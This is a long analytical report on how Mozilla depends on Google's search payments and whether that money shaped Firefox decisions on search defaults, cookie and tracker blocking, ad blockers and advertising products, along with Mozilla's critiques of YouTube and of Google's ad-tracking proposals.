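**Mozilla VPN**, launched in 2020, is a subscription service that hides a user's location from websites and their browsing from their internet provider. Subscription and advertising income rose by $10 million that year, according to gHacks' *Mozilla's revenue increased in 2020 to $496 million*, but Mozilla does not say how much of this came from the VPN. The market is crowded, and Mozilla keeps only part of what subscribers pay because it rents the servers from Mullvad, another VPN company. At $5 a month, Mozilla would need about 8 million subscribers,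 or 4% of Firefox's monthly users, to match Google's $486 million, before paying for any servers. Its 2024 subscription and advertising revenue would equal only about 1.1 million subscribers at that price, even if all of it had come from the VPN, which it certainly did not.

**Fakespot**, a start-up that Mozilla bought in May 2023, used AI to spot fake product reviews. Mozilla built Fakespot into Firefox and shut it down two years later, saying it could not sustain the tool.

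According to Muhlheim and Plohman's *Financing an Open Internet*, the Corporation had already left other businesses in early 2024 because they did not fit its plans. These included Hubs, a virtual reality service, and Mozilla Social, a social network. Muhlheim and Plohman also report that the Corporation's operating profit fell substantially in 2023, because these projects, AI and work on Firefox raised costs while income from search and display advertising fell.

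**Advertising** is now Mozilla's main hope for income outside search. Muhlheim and Plohman blame the 2023 decline on relying too heavily on advertisers from a few industries that had a weak second half of the year. In 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, an advertising technology company whose methods later caused a privacy dispute. Muhlheim and Plohman say the aim is income independent of search.

That income would be independent of search companies, but much of it would still depend on Firefox. Mozilla shows many of its advertisements on Firefox's new tab page, and Firefox users are the most likely customers for its VPN. If fewer people use Firefox, Mozilla loses searches, advertising views and potential subscribers at the same time.

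Mozilla also keeps less of each dollar from these products than of each dollar from Google. Once Firefox exists, an extra search costs Mozilla almost nothing, so nearly the whole royalty can fund other work. A VPN needs servers and customer support, and an advertising business needs a sales team. Mozilla would therefore need considerably more than $486 million in other revenue to replace $486 million in royalties.

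### The layoffs of 2020

Mozilla had already spent money expecting its new products to succeed. In January 2020 it laid off about 70 people because income from those products had not arrived as quickly as planned. In August it cut about 250 more jobs, closed its Taipei office and moved about 60 people to other teams. It reduced its work on developer tools, internal tools and new features for the browser's underlying platform. It also reorganised its security and privacy products to prioritise those that earned money.

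Baker, who had become chief executive that April, blamed the August cuts on the pandemic, which she said had significantly reduced Mozilla's revenue. The full-year figures only modestly support this. Royalties fell by about 2% in 2020, and total income, excluding the previous year's settlement, rose by about $6 million. Baker could not have known in August that the year would end so well, and the advertising market had slumped that spring. But Mozilla had spent slightly more than it earned in 2018, and would have done so again in 2019 without Verizon's money.

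Mozilla was in no immediate danger of running out of cash. Its deficits had been a few million dollars, and it had just booked $338 million from the settlement. It could have kept paying the 250 people it laid off for several years. Instead it kept the money in reserve and cut costs to fit the income it could count on, most of which came from Google. Some of those laid off had been working on the browser itself, so the failure to diversify also hurt Firefox.

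### The turn to AI

Mozilla's current plan for new income relies heavily on AI. In February 2024 the Corporation cut about 60 jobs, wound down several privacy services and moved resources into generative AI. On 16 December 2025 Mozilla named Anthony Enzor-DeMeo as the Corporation's next chief executive (Mozilla, 2025). Enzor-DeMeo wants to turn Firefox into a "modern AI browser".

Many Firefox users do not want AI in their browser, and Mozilla has tried to reassure them. Its statement of goals for 2026, *Investing in a rebel alliance*, includes "no AI at all" among the choices its products should offer. In an August 2026 interview with Moore (2026), *Striking the right balance*, the head of Firefox similarly argued that every user has different expectations of a browser.

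The clearest example of the plan is Smart Window, an optional Firefox window with a built-in AI assistant that uses models from the French developer Mistral. Mozilla has also brought in Exa, which provides web search for AI systems, to help produce answers in Firefox, according to *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026).

Smart Window may be good for users, but if its assistant replaces searches, Mozilla's main income will fall as its costs rise. Mozilla may earn a royalty when someone types a query into the search box. When the same person asks the assistant instead, someone has to pay for the computing power, and Mozilla earns nothing unless it charges for the service, shows advertisements or finds a sponsor.

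If AI companies one day compete to be the default assistant in Firefox, as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo once competed to be the default search engine, Mozilla would have the second bidder it lacks. But it would still depend on payments for a default position, and Google, which has its own AI models, could well be the highest bidder again.

Mozilla expects to spend about $130 million on AI in 2026, about a fifth of its budget of roughly $650 million and twice what subscriptions and advertising brought in during 2024. The spending covers AI features, developer tools, investments in start-ups, grants and fellowships, so only some of it is meant to earn money.

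Two of the AI ventures are separate organisations. Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools, started in March 2023 with a commitment of $30 million from Mozilla. It had no revenue when Muhlheim and Plohman wrote about it. Mozilla Ventures, created in 2022, invests in young companies that share Mozilla's aims. Mozilla supplied all $35 million of its first fund. At the time of Muhlheim and Plohman's account, the fund had invested $12.7 million in 45 companies, an average of about $280,000 each. Mozilla now reports more than 50 such investments. Even if the whole fund grew tenfold, an exceptional result, the $350 million would not replace one year of Google's payments.

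Mozilla has started several smaller businesses as well:

- Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing the data used to train AI, has datasets in more than 450 languages. In September 2026 Mozilla Data Collective (2026) announced that it had raised $5 million and passed its target for annualised revenue.
- Firefox Enterprise is aimed at organisations that want to rely less on a few large technology suppliers. Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026) presented it in October as an independent alternative.
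- Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, received $8.6 million in donations in 2023. Mozilla planned to add a paid email hosting service in 2026.

None of these has yet reported income on the scale of the VPN or advertising business, let alone search.

Mozilla also added another search partner in August 2026, when it built Startpage, a search engine that promises not to track its users, into Firefox in five European countries. Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons, Rijo reports. Mozilla has not published a price, but its past royalties allow a rough estimate. In 2014 Firefox users made more than 100 billion searches and Mozilla earned $323 million in royalties, or about $3 per thousand searches. If users now search half as much, the 2024 royalties work out at about $10 per thousand. At those rates, a billion Startpage searches would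 bring in between $3 million and $10 million a year, at most 2% of what Google pays. Startpage has long bought its results from larger search engines, including Google, so some of that money may originally come from Google's advertisers.

### Has the dependence fallen?

Mozilla's latest accounts cover 2024, before Enzor-DeMeo took over, so they can't show whether the AI plan is working. By the end of 2024, Google's share of the money Mozilla earned from customers had not fallen.

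Mozilla's savings have done more for its independence than any of its products. According to Muhlheim and Plohman, Mozilla kept its reserves only in safe, easily sold bonds until the end of 2022, when it began investing for a return above inflation. At 5% a year after inflation, the $1.39 billion it held at the end of 2024 would earn about $70 million annually, slightly more than subscriptions and advertising combined. To replace Google's payments this way, Mozilla would need about $9.7 billion, seven times as much.

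Mozilla's reserves could therefore sustain it for about three years, but they could not permanently replace Google's money. In August 2026 Mozilla warned that without Google's payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla was arguing against tougher penalties for Google at the time, so it had a strong reason to stress the danger. But its finances make the warning plausible, because it spent $290 million on software development in 2024, and its revenue from subscriptions and advertising would have covered less than a quarter of that.

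## Which decisions about Firefox did the search money shape?

Search income clearly influenced Mozilla's choice of default search engine for Firefox. It may also have delayed the blocking of tracking cookies and discouraged Mozilla from building an ad blocker, though no known document or witness confirms either. Mozilla also made decisions that cost Google money, even while Google was its main source of income.

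### A test for influence

Many decisions about Firefox have suited Google, and Google has paid Mozilla for most of its life, so it is easy to connect the two. But a browser maker can have other reasons for the same decision, such as keeping websites working. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Would the alternative have cost Google money?
2. What did Mozilla do, and when?
3. What did browsers with other sources of income do?
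4. Does any document or witness connect the decision with the search deal?

Influence counts as shown if a document, or a witness in a position to know, links the decision to search income. It is plausible if the decision protected that income but nobody has produced such evidence. It is unsupported if the decision went against Google's interests or another explanation fits better.

Google earns advertising money in two ways. It sells search advertisements, whose revenue it shares with Mozilla, and places display advertisements on other companies' websites, from which Mozilla gets nothing. In 2024 Google took in $198 billion from search and about $30 billion from other companies' sites. Stopping trackers in a browser mostly hurts the display business, while hiding search advertisements hurts both Google's main business and Mozilla's royalties.

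| Decision | Did it favour Google? | Influence of search income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google as the default search engine | Yes | Shown, as one reason among several |
| No privacy-focused default in private windows | Yes | Plausible |
| Cookie block postponed, 2013 | Yes | Plausible |
| Trackers blocked by default, 2019 and 2022 | No | Unsupported |
| No built-in ad blocker on computers | Yes | Plausible |
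| Support for powerful ad-blocking extensions | No | Unsupported |
| Copy-protected video, 2014 | Slightly | Unsupported |
| Purchase of Anonym, 2024 | No | Shown, but indirect |
| Ad-measurement trial, 2024 | No | Plausible, but indirect |
| Terms of use, 2025 | No | Plausible, but indirect |

"Indirect" means that Mozilla was trying to become less dependent on search income, which is a different thing from trying to protect it.

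Safari and Brave are the most useful browsers to compare with Firefox. Google pays Apple to be Safari's default search engine, so Safari shows what a browser maker can do while taking Google's money. The payment was about $20 billion in 2022, only about 5% of Apple's revenue, so Apple would survive without it. Brave, which Brendan Eich co-founded in 2015 after leaving Mozilla, gets most of its revenue from its own advertising, search engine and subscriptions.

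Neither company is a neutral yardstick. Apple uses privacy to sell devices, and Brave's own advertisements face less competition when it blocks everyone else's.

| | Firefox | Safari | Brave | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party cookies, by default | Known trackers blocked in 2019, the rest isolated in 2022 | Partly blocked from its early years, trackers limited in 2017, all blocked in 2020 | Blocked | Allowed; Google dropped a plan to block them |
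| Built-in ad blocker | iPhone and iPad only, since 2026, off by default | None | On by default | Only for sites with especially intrusive advertisements |
| Ad-blocking extensions | May inspect and stop each request | Must give the browser a list of rules | Full powers for a few leading blockers | Must give the browser a list of rules |

### Google as the default

Google keeps records of people's searches and uses them to select advertisements. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, Firefox by default sends the search provider what users type before they finish the search, so that the provider can suggest searches. Users can turn this off or pick another provider, but most keep the defaults. That makes Google an awkward choice of default search provider for a company that calls privacy "fundamental to a healthy internet".

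Mozilla defends its choice of Google mainly on quality. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, filed in the antitrust case against Google, Mozilla (2025) cited Baker's testimony that Google was far ahead of its competitors when Mozilla first chose it. Google was also the most willing to accept Mozilla's conditions that the deal not be exclusive and that users be able to choose another engine.

In a document that became a trial exhibit, Mozilla explained that it kept renewing the contract partly because Google offered "the best monetization rates", which paid for research, improvements to Firefox and advocacy. This is direct evidence that search income influenced the decision, and it contradicts a later passage in the same brief, where Mozilla's lawyers wrote that the choice was "strictly based" on what users prefer.

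Mozilla might well have chosen Google without being paid, because any browser maker that wants to keep its users has a good reason to give them the search engine they like. Brave used Google as its default in the United States until October 2021, when it made its own search engine the default for new users.

Mozilla could also have asked each new user to choose a search engine. Google argued in a motion in the antitrust case that it had never imposed a single default, and that Apple and Mozilla had designed their browsers to have one. That may be true, but Mozilla had a financial reason to prefer this design, because it could sell the default position. Baker's explanation was that people open a browser to find things and need search to work immediately.

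The privacy case for another search engine is strongest in private windows, where Firefox deletes the browsing history once the user closes the window. Gabriel Weinberg, chief executive of DuckDuckGo, a search company that promises not to track its users, testified in 2023 that it had pitched itself as the default for private browsing to Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and Opera without success, NBC New York reported. DuckDuckGo concluded that each company's contract with Google was "the key thing" preventing a deal.

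Weinberg runs a competitor to Google and saw only one side of these negotiations. The talks with Apple, about 20 meetings and calls between 2016 and 2019, are the best documented, but the witnesses disagreed about them. Weinberg called the Google contract the elephant in the room. John Giannandrea, an Apple executive, said he did not know of any plan to switch. He worried instead that DuckDuckGo would probably have to share some user data with Microsoft in return for the search information it got from the company.

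Muhlheim, of Mozilla, testified that the Google agreement had never prevented a deal with one of Google's competitors. He and Weinberg could both be right, because a contract can allow a second default and still make it expensive. Mozilla would give up Google's royalty on every search in a private window and get whatever DuckDuckGo could afford. The search money could therefore plausibly have influenced Mozilla's decision, but Weinberg, the only witness who says it did, was inferring Mozilla's motive from outside the company.

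### The cookie block of 2013

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, for example to remember that someone has logged in. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose content appears on the page, often an advertising network. A network with advertisements on thousands of sites can use its cookie to recognise the same browser on all of them and record what the person reads.

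In February 2013, The Verge (2013) reported that Firefox would start blocking cookies from advertising networks by default. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, contributed the code. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla postpones default blocking of third party cookies in Firefox* (2013) explained that Firefox, like Safari, would accept cookies only from sites the user had already visited.

Mozilla planned to include Mayer's block in Firefox 22, due that June, but the block never became the default. In May Mozilla switched it off in the beta version. In June it tied the project to the Cookie Clearinghouse, a new scheme at Stanford for drawing up lists of exceptions. By November that work was on hold as well, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Firefox cookie blocking effort delayed again, as Mozilla commitment wavers* (2013), and Mozilla would not promise to use the result even if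 Stanford finished it.

The block would have cost Google money. Google's DoubleClick business used third-party cookies to place advertisements across the web, and Google valued them enough to get round the same block in Safari. In 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case over this. But the rule favoured companies whose sites people visit, and nearly everyone visits a Google site, so Google was better placed than most of its competitors. Smaller advertising networks had more to lose because people don't deliberately visit their sites.

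Mozilla said that the block stopped some harmless cookies and allowed some tracking cookies. If a shop runs its shopping basket from a second web address that the customer has never visited, the browser refuses that address's cookie, and the basket may stop working. But a company that tracks people can set cookies on other sites after a user has visited its own site just once.

Eich (2013), then Mozilla's technology chief, noted in *The Cookie Clearinghouse* that Safari users who ran into a broken site were told to disable cookie blocking, and that many apparently never turned it back on. He concluded that the only credible solution was a central service with one list of sites to block and another of exceptions.

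These were real problems, but Mozilla was also under pressure. IAPP (2013), an association of privacy professionals, noted that the online advertising industry had criticised the plan. A Mozilla spokesperson said in a statement that the company had been gathering views from "stakeholders across the digital media ecosystem" (AdExchanger, *Mozilla Delays Blocking Third-Party Cookies*). Eich mentioned feedback from "concerned site owners" (Softpedia, *There are too many problems with the current implementation*, 2013) and promised that Mozilla would still ship a version that was on by default.

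Advertisers and publishers probably contributed to the delay. Google belonged to that industry, but nobody has produced evidence that it used its search contract to push for the delay.

The timing also suggests that Google's money was not the main cause of the delay. If Mozilla had delayed the block for fear of losing Google's payments, it could have introduced it during the three years when Yahoo paid for the US default. Instead, it added tracking protection only to private windows, in 2015. This evidence is not conclusive, because Yahoo also sold advertising that relied on cookies, and Mozilla may have expected to need Google again. But broken websites and pressure from the wider industry explain the delay at least as well as the search deal does.

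### Blocking trackers by default

Mozilla kept Eich's promise in 2019, about six years late, with a feature called Enhanced Tracking Protection. It blocked third-party cookies from known trackers, including DoubleClick, using a list compiled by the company Disconnect. Mozilla turned it on for new users in June and for everyone in September.

In June 2022 Mozilla began giving all Firefox desktop users Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate store of cookies for each website. An advertising network that appears on both a newspaper's site and a shop's can still set a cookie on each, but it cannot use the two cookies to tell that the same person visited both.

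The two features address the problems Eich described in 2013. Enhanced Tracking Protection relies on a central list, as Eich recommended, and Total Cookie Protection lets cookies keep working within each site, so fewer sites break. That makes Mozilla's explanation for the delay easier to believe.

Google probably lost a noticeable amount of money. In 2019 it published an experiment in which large publishers earned about half as much from advertising without third-party cookies. Google took in about $21.5 billion that year from advertisements on other companies' sites. If Firefox users accounted for 4% of that, halving their share would cut revenue by about $430 million. Google passes roughly two-thirds of this revenue to publishers, so its own loss would have been around $140 million a year. The loss could have been much lower, because many Firefox users already blocked advertisements. Even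 so, it would not be trivial compared with the roughly $400 million Google was paying Mozilla.

Mozilla took this step when Google was its main source of revenue and their contract was due to end the following year. Google renewed the contract anyway, and its implied payment rose by a fifth in 2021. Mozilla's accounts show no sign that Google paid less because of tracking protection, even if it ever threatened to.

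Safari blocked trackers by default about two years before Firefox did. In September 2017 Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which limited how long trackers could use their cookies, and in March 2020 it blocked third-party cookies altogether. Mozilla nevertheless told the antitrust court that its own privacy features had forced larger companies to follow, and quoted Apple's thanks for an "anti-tracking policy which served as inspiration for ours". Apple was thanking Mozilla for a written policy on which kinds of tracking a browser should prevent.

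Search money does not explain that gap very well. Apple was taking far more from Google than Mozilla was, so accepting the money did not by itself stop a browser maker from blocking trackers. Dependence on the money might have stopped Mozilla, which, unlike Apple, could not afford to lose it. But when Apple acted, Yahoo was still paying to be Firefox's default search engine in the US.

One smaller decision does fit the suspicion that search money influenced Firefox. In March 2018 Mozilla released Facebook Container, an extension that separates a person's Facebook account from the rest of their browsing, but it never released an equivalent for Google. This could have innocent explanations. The extension came out just after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Isolating Google would also disrupt more of the web, because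 so many people use a Google account to sign in to other sites. Mozilla also has a general version of the tool, which people can set up for Google themselves.

### The missing ad blocker

An ad blocker checks each item a web page tries to load against a list of known advertising addresses and stops the ones that match. Some ad blockers also hide advertisements that arrive as part of the page. The Brave browser does this by default. Firefox had no built-in ad blocker until 1 September 2026, when Mozilla introduced one for the iPhone and iPad.

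The new blocker uses a public list called EasyList, according to Mozilla's *Reduce clutter and distractions with Ad Blocker for Firefox on iOS*. It is off by default and does not block search advertisements. Mozilla's *Block ads in Firefox for iOS* lists Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo among the search engines whose advertisements will still appear. The blocker also allows sponsored items on Firefox's own home page.

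These exceptions cover the main kinds of advertising that earn Mozilla money. Part of the explanation is technical. Search advertisements come from the search engine's own servers, mixed in with the results, so a blocker that stops requests to advertising companies will miss them. But the Apple technology that Mozilla used can also hide parts of a page, so Mozilla could have hidden these advertisements too.

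However, Brave has no Google royalties to protect, and its standard setting also generally allows advertisements that a site serves itself. Users have to choose a stricter setting to remove them.

On computers, Mozilla leaves ad blocking to extensions. It says these let people choose the tools that suit them, and that advertising pays for much of the open web. It may be reconsidering. In early 2026 it added Brave's ad-blocking engine to Firefox 149, but disabled and without any block lists. The developer described the change as a prototype, according to Linuxiac's *Mozilla Firefox Quietly Adds Brave’s Adblock Engine*. Kaul, who works on the engine at Brave, was pleased to see Mozilla "finally start taking ad & tracker blocking seriously" in *Firefox browser has started shipping Brave's adblock-rust engine*.

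Mozilla would lose most of its royalties if it blocked search advertisements for everyone. A blocker that exempted those advertisements would cost Mozilla little directly, yet it went more than 20 years without building one. It may have wanted to avoid annoying Google. It may also have wanted to avoid annoying publishers, who might have responded by turning Firefox users away. Safari has no built-in ad blocker either, although Apple could easily afford one.

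The exception for search advertisements is the better evidence of influence, because it protects the royalties so precisely. But Mozilla would have the same reason to make that exception if Microsoft or Yahoo were paying, because it depends on search advertising for its income.

### Ad-blocking extensions

Mozilla's treatment of ad-blocking extensions is some of the strongest evidence against Google's influence on Firefox. Traditionally, an extension could examine each request a page made and decide on the spot whether to block it. Google changed Chrome's rules so that an extension must give the browser a list of instructions in advance, and the browser does the blocking.

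Google argued that the change was safer because extensions would no longer need to see everything a person loads. The change also limited the number of filtering rules and made blockers less adaptable. In 2024, Google began disabling older extensions, including uBlock Origin, one of the most popular and powerful ad blockers.

Mozilla adopted much of the new system but kept the older blocking method alongside it, so uBlock Origin still works fully in Firefox. About 10 million people, or 5% of Firefox's monthly users, use the extension, which also removes search advertisements. If each of them would otherwise earn Mozilla the average of about $2.40 a year from Google, the extension costs Mozilla about $24 million a year.

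Enzor-DeMeo, the Corporation's chief executive, gave a much larger figure in an interview with The Verge, quoted in Tsai's *New Mozilla CEO*. He estimated that blocking ad blockers in Firefox would bring in another $150 million. That is almost a third of what Google pays. He did not want to do it and said it felt "off-mission". In September 2026 Mozilla repeated that it would keep supporting ad blockers.

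Allowing powerful ad blockers is less of a sacrifice than it seems. The estimate is presumably based on the optimistic assumption that few people would leave in protest. Powerful ad blocking is one of the clearest reasons to use Firefox now that Chrome restricts it, so Mozilla may be protecting its user numbers as well as its principles. Still, Google's own policy and revenue both favored restricting ad blockers, so if its payments gave it much control over Firefox's features, it would surely have used that control here.

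### Copy-protected video

In May 2014 Mozilla agreed to support Encrypted Media Extensions in Firefox, a compromise that it openly disliked and that had little to do with the search deal. This new web standard let websites play copy-protected video through a closed component in the browser. Film studios require streaming services to use copy protection, software that stops viewers from saving or sharing a film. The closed component conflicted with Mozilla's commitment to open source because outsiders can't inspect or change it.

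Baker explained that Google, Microsoft and Apple had already adopted the system and that Mozilla could not change the industry's direction alone. Firefox's market share was too small to make studios give way, and without the component, its users would have to open another browser to watch a film. Mozilla chose a component from Adobe, ran it in a sandbox that limited its access to the computer, and let people switch it off.

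Google had helped write the standard and presumably welcomed the decision, but it had little reason to pay Mozilla for it. If Mozilla had refused, some people would have moved to Chrome to watch films, and Google would no longer have owed royalties on their searches.

A small browser often has to follow larger ones, whoever funds it. By 2014 the largest browser belonged to Google, which also paid Mozilla, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Mozilla was following the market or deferring to Google as its funder.

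### Anonym and the turn to advertising

Since 2024, some of the fiercest disputes about Firefox have concerned Mozilla's own advertising business. The search deal influenced Mozilla's decisions about that business by giving it a strong reason to find other income. The decisions are very unlikely to have been favours to Google, because Mozilla was trying to earn money that did not come from search.

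In June 2024, Mozilla bought Anonym, which two former Meta executives had founded in 2022 to measure whether advertisements work. To learn whether an advertisement led to sales, a shop normally has to compare its customer list with a platform's list of people who saw the advertisement, so one company ends up with the other's data. Anonym matches the two lists in a secure system and gives the shop only combined results.

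Critics saw the purchase as a privacy company joining the advertising industry. Mozilla replied in its brief that Anonym lets companies measure advertising "without sharing user-level data with ad platforms". It also accepted that insisting on privacy would limit both the kinds of advertising it could sell and the income it could make. When government lawyers pointed to another independent browser company's advertising as a model, Muhlheim said that many of that company's practices did not fit the way Mozilla does business. (The brief does not name the company, but its footnotes cite stories about Opera.)

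Muhlheim had also said that the advertising business was meant to earn income independent of search. This shows that Mozilla's dependence on search money influenced the purchase of Anonym. Mozilla kept Anonym despite the criticism.

### The ad-measurement trial

In July 2024, less than a month after the purchase, Mozilla released Firefox 128 with an experimental feature called Privacy-Preserving Attribution. "Attribution" is the industry's word for working out which sales followed from an advertisement. Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* describes how it would have worked:

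1. A website that shows an advertisement asks Firefox to remember it, and Firefox stores a short record on the user's device.
2. If the user later visits the advertiser's site and buys something, that site can ask Firefox for a report.
3. Firefox encrypts the report and sends it to a separate service. The advertiser does not see it.
4. The service combines many people's reports, adds random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual, and sends the advertiser the totals.

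Mozilla hoped that advertisers would have less reason to track people if they could get their totals this way. But it turned the setting on for everyone and left people to find out how to turn it off. In *"Privacy-Preserving" Attribution* (2024), Privacy Guides objected that Mozilla had developed the software with Meta and given advertisers another tracking tool, although ordinary content-blocking extensions could stop it. The website compared the episode to 2017, when Mozilla angered users by installing an extension that promoted the television series *Mr. Robot*.

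In September 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a Firefox feature with Austria's data protection authority. The group conceded in *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024) that the feature might be better than tracking with cookies. Its main objection was that Mozilla had moved the tracking into the browser without asking anyone's permission.

Mozilla told Reuters that the technology was a limited test and part of its effort to improve invasive advertising (Mukherjee, *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking*). It stood by the technology but admitted in *A New Way for Advertising* that it needed to communicate better with its community.

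The experiment never ran. Mozilla says it had planned to use only two of its own websites, and that delays meant the results would no longer be useful for the web standard they were meant to inform. Mozilla removed the feature from Firefox. So noyb was right that Mozilla had switched on a setting without asking users, but Firefox never collected the advertising reports that people were worried about.

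Mozilla announced its work with Meta on this kind of measurement in February 2022, more than two years before it bought Anonym, so the trial was probably not a result of the purchase, despite the timing. Mozilla stood to gain if advertisers accepted methods that protect privacy, since those are the only methods it is willing to sell. Its search for new income plausibly influenced the trial, but an interest in reducing tracking would have led to much the same experiment. Nothing suggests that Google's payments played any direct part.

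### The terms-of-use dispute

In February 2025 Mozilla gave Firefox formal terms of use for the first time. Under one clause, users gave Mozilla a "nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide license" to use information they entered through Firefox to help them browse as they had asked. Many readers took this as a claim on everything they typed. They also noticed that Mozilla had removed from its website a promise that it had never sold personal data and never would.

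Mozilla replied that, to make the browser work, it needed permission to handle what people typed, and that it was not claiming ownership of it. Within days it rewrote the clause to say so, keeping the licence but limiting it to doing what users request.

Mozilla explained the missing promise by saying that some laws, including California's, define a "sale" of data so broadly that it can cover sharing data in return for any kind of benefit. Mozilla shares some data with partners to keep Firefox "commercially viable", for example when it shows sponsored suggestions or advertisements on the new tab page. It said that before sharing data, it removes identifying details, combines the data into totals or uses other technical protections. Mozilla now says that it does not sell data in the way most people understand the word, but it did not restore the old absolute promise.

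Mozilla gave advertising partnerships as one reason it could no longer make the promise. It did not mention the Google deal in its explanation. The connection with search income is indirect, in that Mozilla wants advertising revenue largely because it depends so heavily on Google.

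## Did Mozilla's public advocacy spare Google?

For the most part, Mozilla's public advocacy did not spare Google, even though Google pays it. The Mozilla Foundation campaigned for years against YouTube, which Google owns, and Firefox engineers have publicly opposed several of Google's plans for the web. But Mozilla said much less about faults in Google's websites that drove people away from Firefox.

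### The YouTube studies

YouTube's recommendation algorithm predicts what each viewer will want to watch. In 2018 a YouTube executive said that at least 70% of viewing time came from its recommendations. The Foundation began collecting complaints about them in 2019 and published 28 stories from people who had ended up watching disturbing or extreme videos, which it called "regrets".

YouTube did not give outside researchers the data to check these stories, so in 2020 the Foundation released RegretsReporter, an extension for Firefox and Chrome. A volunteer who regretted watching a video could click a button to report it. The extension recorded how the volunteer had reached the video and, with permission, up to five YouTube pages they had opened beforehand. It also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so researchers could calculate how often people had regrets.

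According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them reported anything. They sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. A team of 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter then judged about a third of the reported videos against YouTube's own rules. The main findings were:

- YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.
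- Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.
- The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.
- About 12% of the reported videos, in the assistants' judgement, should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended.
- YouTube later removed about 9% of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported. By the time of the reports, these had 160 million views between them.

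If recommendations account for about 70% of viewing, they should account for about 70% of regrets even if recommended videos are no worse than others, so the 71% figure is weak evidence against them. The 40% figure is better evidence because it compares rates.

Mozilla acknowledged that its volunteers were not typical YouTube users, that each decided what counted as a regret, and that the study could not show why YouTube had recommended any particular video. People who join a campaign about bad recommendations are probably also quicker to notice them.

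A second study, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (September 2022), had a stronger design. It tested the controls that are supposed to let people reject videos on YouTube. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to the site, and the researchers divided volunteers into groups. Each group's button sent YouTube one of four signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a control group the button did nothing, so the researchers could see what YouTube would have recommended anyway.

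The 22,722 participants supplied data on almost 568 million recommended videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. Screen Rant reported that "Dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reported that YouTube rejected the study, saying its method ignored how the controls actually work. That objection has some merit, since someone who dislikes one video may not want to lose every similar one. But people who click "Not interested" presumably do expect to see fewer similar videos.

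These studies were unwelcome to Google. They criticized the feature behind most of YouTube's viewing, and therefore much of its advertising income, and the 2021 report urged governments to force YouTube to open its algorithm to scrutiny. It also disclosed that Google was Firefox's default search engine in many regions. Even so, Google's payments to Mozilla show no sign of retaliation.

### Mozilla's objections to Google's web plans

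Browser makers usually discuss new web features before adopting them, because websites need to work in every browser. Mozilla publishes a position on each proposal. A "negative" position means Mozilla thinks the proposal in its current form would not be good for the web. Google can still add the feature to Chrome alone, but a feature that works in only one browser is less useful to websites and unlikely to become a standard.

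Mozilla opposed these four Google plans:

| Plan | Purpose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) | Target advertisements at groups of people with similar browsing habits | Dropped in early 2022 |
| Topics | Target advertisements using a few general interests | Launched in Chrome; Google announced its retirement in 2025 |
| Protected Audience | Choose advertisements inside the browser, using data from several sites | Launched in Chrome; Google announced its retirement in 2025 |
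| Web Environment Integrity | Let websites check that a visitor's device and software are genuine | Dropped in November 2023, with a narrower version for Android apps |

FLoC was meant to let advertisers keep targeting people without third-party cookies. Chrome would put each user in a cohort of perhaps several thousand people with similar browsing habits and give websites the cohort's ID. Advertisers could learn what the group liked without seeing any one person's history.

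Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, published in June 2021, called the idea "compelling" but found that the cohort number would help trackers pick out individuals. Trackers can already sort people by details such as browser, computer and language, a technique called fingerprinting. If fingerprinting divides people into 8,000 groups, a cohort of 10,000 people spread evenly across them would have only one or two members in each group.

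Cohorts would also change about weekly, so a tracker that recognised someone over several weeks could use the sequence of cohort numbers to narrow the search further. Because every website would see the same number, FLoC would partly undo Total Cookie Protection, which stops sites from connecting their records of the same person. Google proposed to suppress cohorts linked to sensitive subjects, but Mozilla doubted this would work because a cohort might look harmless overall even if its French-speaking members were unusually likely to visit a sensitive site.

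Google gave little explanation when it replaced FLoC with Topics, which told websites about a person's general interests. But in W3C TAG's *Early design review for the Topics API*, Google presented the new design as a response to criticism of FLoC, including from other browser makers. The TAG reviews proposals for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. Mozilla was one of several critics, so it deserves some of the credit for the change.

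Mozilla opposed Topics too, as did the TAG and the team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Kleber (2023), a Google engineer, conceded that after these responses Topics in its current form was unlikely to win support from several browsers. But when two new papers on Topics appeared that summer, Thomson (2023), a Mozilla engineer, said readers could take them as vindicating Google's position or repudiating it.

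Thomson was blunter about Protected Audience, concluding in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Will Google's Privacy Sandbox Protect Advertisers (and Google) More than You?* that it "protects advertisers (and Google) more than it protects you".

Google launched both systems in Chrome despite these objections. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire them, citing low adoption (Chavez 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The next month, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Xiao (2025) added that advertisers had less need for Topics because Chrome was keeping third-party cookies, and that no other browser engine had shown interest in it.

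Mozilla's refusal to adopt Topics helped to isolate it, but Google's decision to keep third-party cookies probably mattered more. The outcome did little for privacy, since Chrome users could still be tracked through those cookies.

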